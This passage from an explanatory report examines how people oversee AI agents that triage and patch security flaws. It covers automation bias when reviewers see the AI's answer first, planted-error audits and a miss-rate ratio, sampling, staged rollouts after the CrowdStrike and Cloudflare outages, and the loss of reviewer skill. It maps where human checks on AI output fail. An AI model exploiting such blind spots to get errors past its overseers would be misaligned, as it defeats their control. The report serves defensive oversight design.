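Xu and colleagues reported results separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. For questions on which the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct. But where the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer is needed, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.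 The researchers also tried splitting each question into parts and giving people the parts the AI was unsure of. This helped with questions about long texts but made no difference when people had to detect deception.

### Judging before the AI does

Another way to protect a reviewer's judgment is to ask for it before showing the AI's. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) uses the example of engineers looking for hazards in new machines to explain why the order might matter. Suppose an AI lists the dangers of a care robot and concentrates on collisions and broken parts. An engineer who starts from that list will spend most of the time checking it, and may never think of a resident with dementia who doesn't respond to the robot's warnings. An engineer who does think of this danger may doubt it because the AI left it out. Siddique proposes that people and the AI work separately and then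 combine their findings.

Siddique offers a theory and no experiment, but two studies, neither involving patches, are consistent with it. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdict missed far more of the emails it had wrongly cleared than analysts who worked unaided. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI when they had to form their own judgment first.

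Reviewers who form their own judgment before seeing the AI's patch have to do much of the work that the AI was supposed to save. A quicker version is to write down, before opening the patch, where the root cause seems to be and how else an attacker might reach it. A reviewer of the Spring AI flaw who had noted that the evaluator was too powerful would quickly have seen that escaping a few characters didn't change that. Ghanem requires an independent first judgment wherever a person approves individual actions, which in practice limits it to the riskier changes. Even there, the practice will last only if managers allow time for it, and Siddique expects them to cut that time once they see an AI produce an analysis in minutes.

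### Planted errors and samples

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by copying Microsoft's method. It mixes patches it knows are faulty into the queue, counts how many the reviewers approve, and makes sure none reaches customers. Ghanem recommends doing this regularly, partly because people stay more alert when they expect to find something.

Small tests give only a rough answer. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. Ghanem therefore proposes a ratio:

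*ρ* = share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses / share of planted errors that the reviewer misses

A reviewer can be assessed by the ratio of the share of the AI's own errors they miss to the share of planted errors they miss. A ratio of 1 suggests that the reviewer's blind spots are unrelated to the AI's. If a reviewer misses 60% of the AI's errors but only 30% of planted ones, the ratio is 2, and a test using only planted errors would make the review look much better than it is. Calculating the ratio requires a set of the AI's real mistakes, which someone has to find by other means.

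Sampling is one way to do this. Suppose a team closely examines 20 of the 78 patches that the AI reviewer accepted in the calculation above. About four of them are likely to be wrong. Even if the team spots only two, it learns that the AI reviewer is letting bad patches through, and it can search the other 58 for the same mistakes.

Random sampling works poorly for very rare errors. At the attack rate in the SOC described earlier, there would be roughly one missed attack among 50,000 cleared alerts. An analyst who read 500 of them at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. Analysts would do better to concentrate on alerts from the most valuable systems, or to plant simulated attacks and see whether the AI clears them.

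Ghanem predicts that, when there are very many items, auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve everything. Nobody has tested this. A 10% sample contains only about 10% of the errors, whereas Microsoft's analysts still caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails when they looked at all of them. Auditing a sample could catch more only if people were approving items almost without checking them, or if each error found in the sample led the team to many others.

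### CrowdStrike and release in stages

Some errors will get past every reviewer, so the number of machines a bad change reaches also matters. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the program that watches its customers' Windows computers for attacks. About 8.5 million computers crashed and kept restarting, which disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The update was the kind of routine, automated security change that companies now want to give to AI agents, though AI did not write this one.

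CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the fault to a new detection feature that expected 21 pieces of information, when the program on the customer's computer supplied only 20. According to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*, the mismatch escaped notice partly because the 21st field had at first contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program did not need to look up the missing value. The July 19 update put a specific condition in that field. The program then read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

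CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but those already stuck in the cycle of crashes often needed manual repair. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the affected program's installations to be back online. An update that looks easy to reverse, as this one did, can be reversed only on machines that still work well enough to receive the correction.

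In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group of machines and waits to see whether they keep working before sending it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, the fault would have hit about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged release for these updates, along with checks that the number of inputs matches.

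Staged release protects only the changes that go through it. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, gradually released a change to protect customers against a serious flaw in React. When an internal testing tool couldn't handle that change, engineers switched the tool off through a different system, which applied the setting everywhere at once. This caused a 25-minute outage that affected 28% of the company's web traffic, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*. In this case, reversing the second change ended the problem.

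Both failures were obvious within minutes, but a fix that treats only the symptom would set off no alarm at any stage of the rollout, so reviewers and further test attacks have to catch it before release. A staged rollout also leaves most users unprotected for longer, while attackers can already study the fix.

### Can people who stop diagnosing flaws still judge fixes?

All these arrangements assume that the reviewer knows enough to recognise a bad fix. If AI agents do most of the diagnosis, reviewers may gradually lose that knowledge. Ghanem traces the worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it four decades ago as an irony of automation. The more reliable a machine is, the less often people have to take over and the less practice they get. The cases left to them also tend to be the hardest.

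People could still do some kinds of checking, since anyone who can run a program can confirm that a particular input still crashes it. But reviewers would gradually lose the ability to work out where a flaw comes from, which they need in order to notice that a patch has missed a second route to the same flaw.

The evidence from security work on whether using AI erodes people's skills is indirect. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The experiment measured how they performed while using the tool, not whether they became worse at the task afterwards. There was a hint in Microsoft's trial that skill at triage depends on recent practice, which AI triage would reduce.

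Malik's account of Microsoft's network agents shows another way expertise could decline. The agents' instructions came from watching engineers fix faults and recording what they did, which preserves knowledge that would otherwise be lost when senior staff leave. But as the agents take over the familiar faults, engineers will provide fewer new examples of how to handle them. The agents also learn from their own results, which may be enough for faults that rarely change. Attackers, however, change their methods, so a security team's written procedures and its people's skills could become outdated at the same time.

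Ghanem proposes that reviewers regularly practice diagnosing flaws without AI, and that the company test whether the practice works by tracking how many planted faults they find unaided. A team that handles 50 vulnerabilities a month might set aside five for people to diagnose before they see the agent's version. If the share of planted faults they found unaided kept falling, the team would need to set aside more vulnerabilities or stop counting those reviewers' approval as a safeguard.
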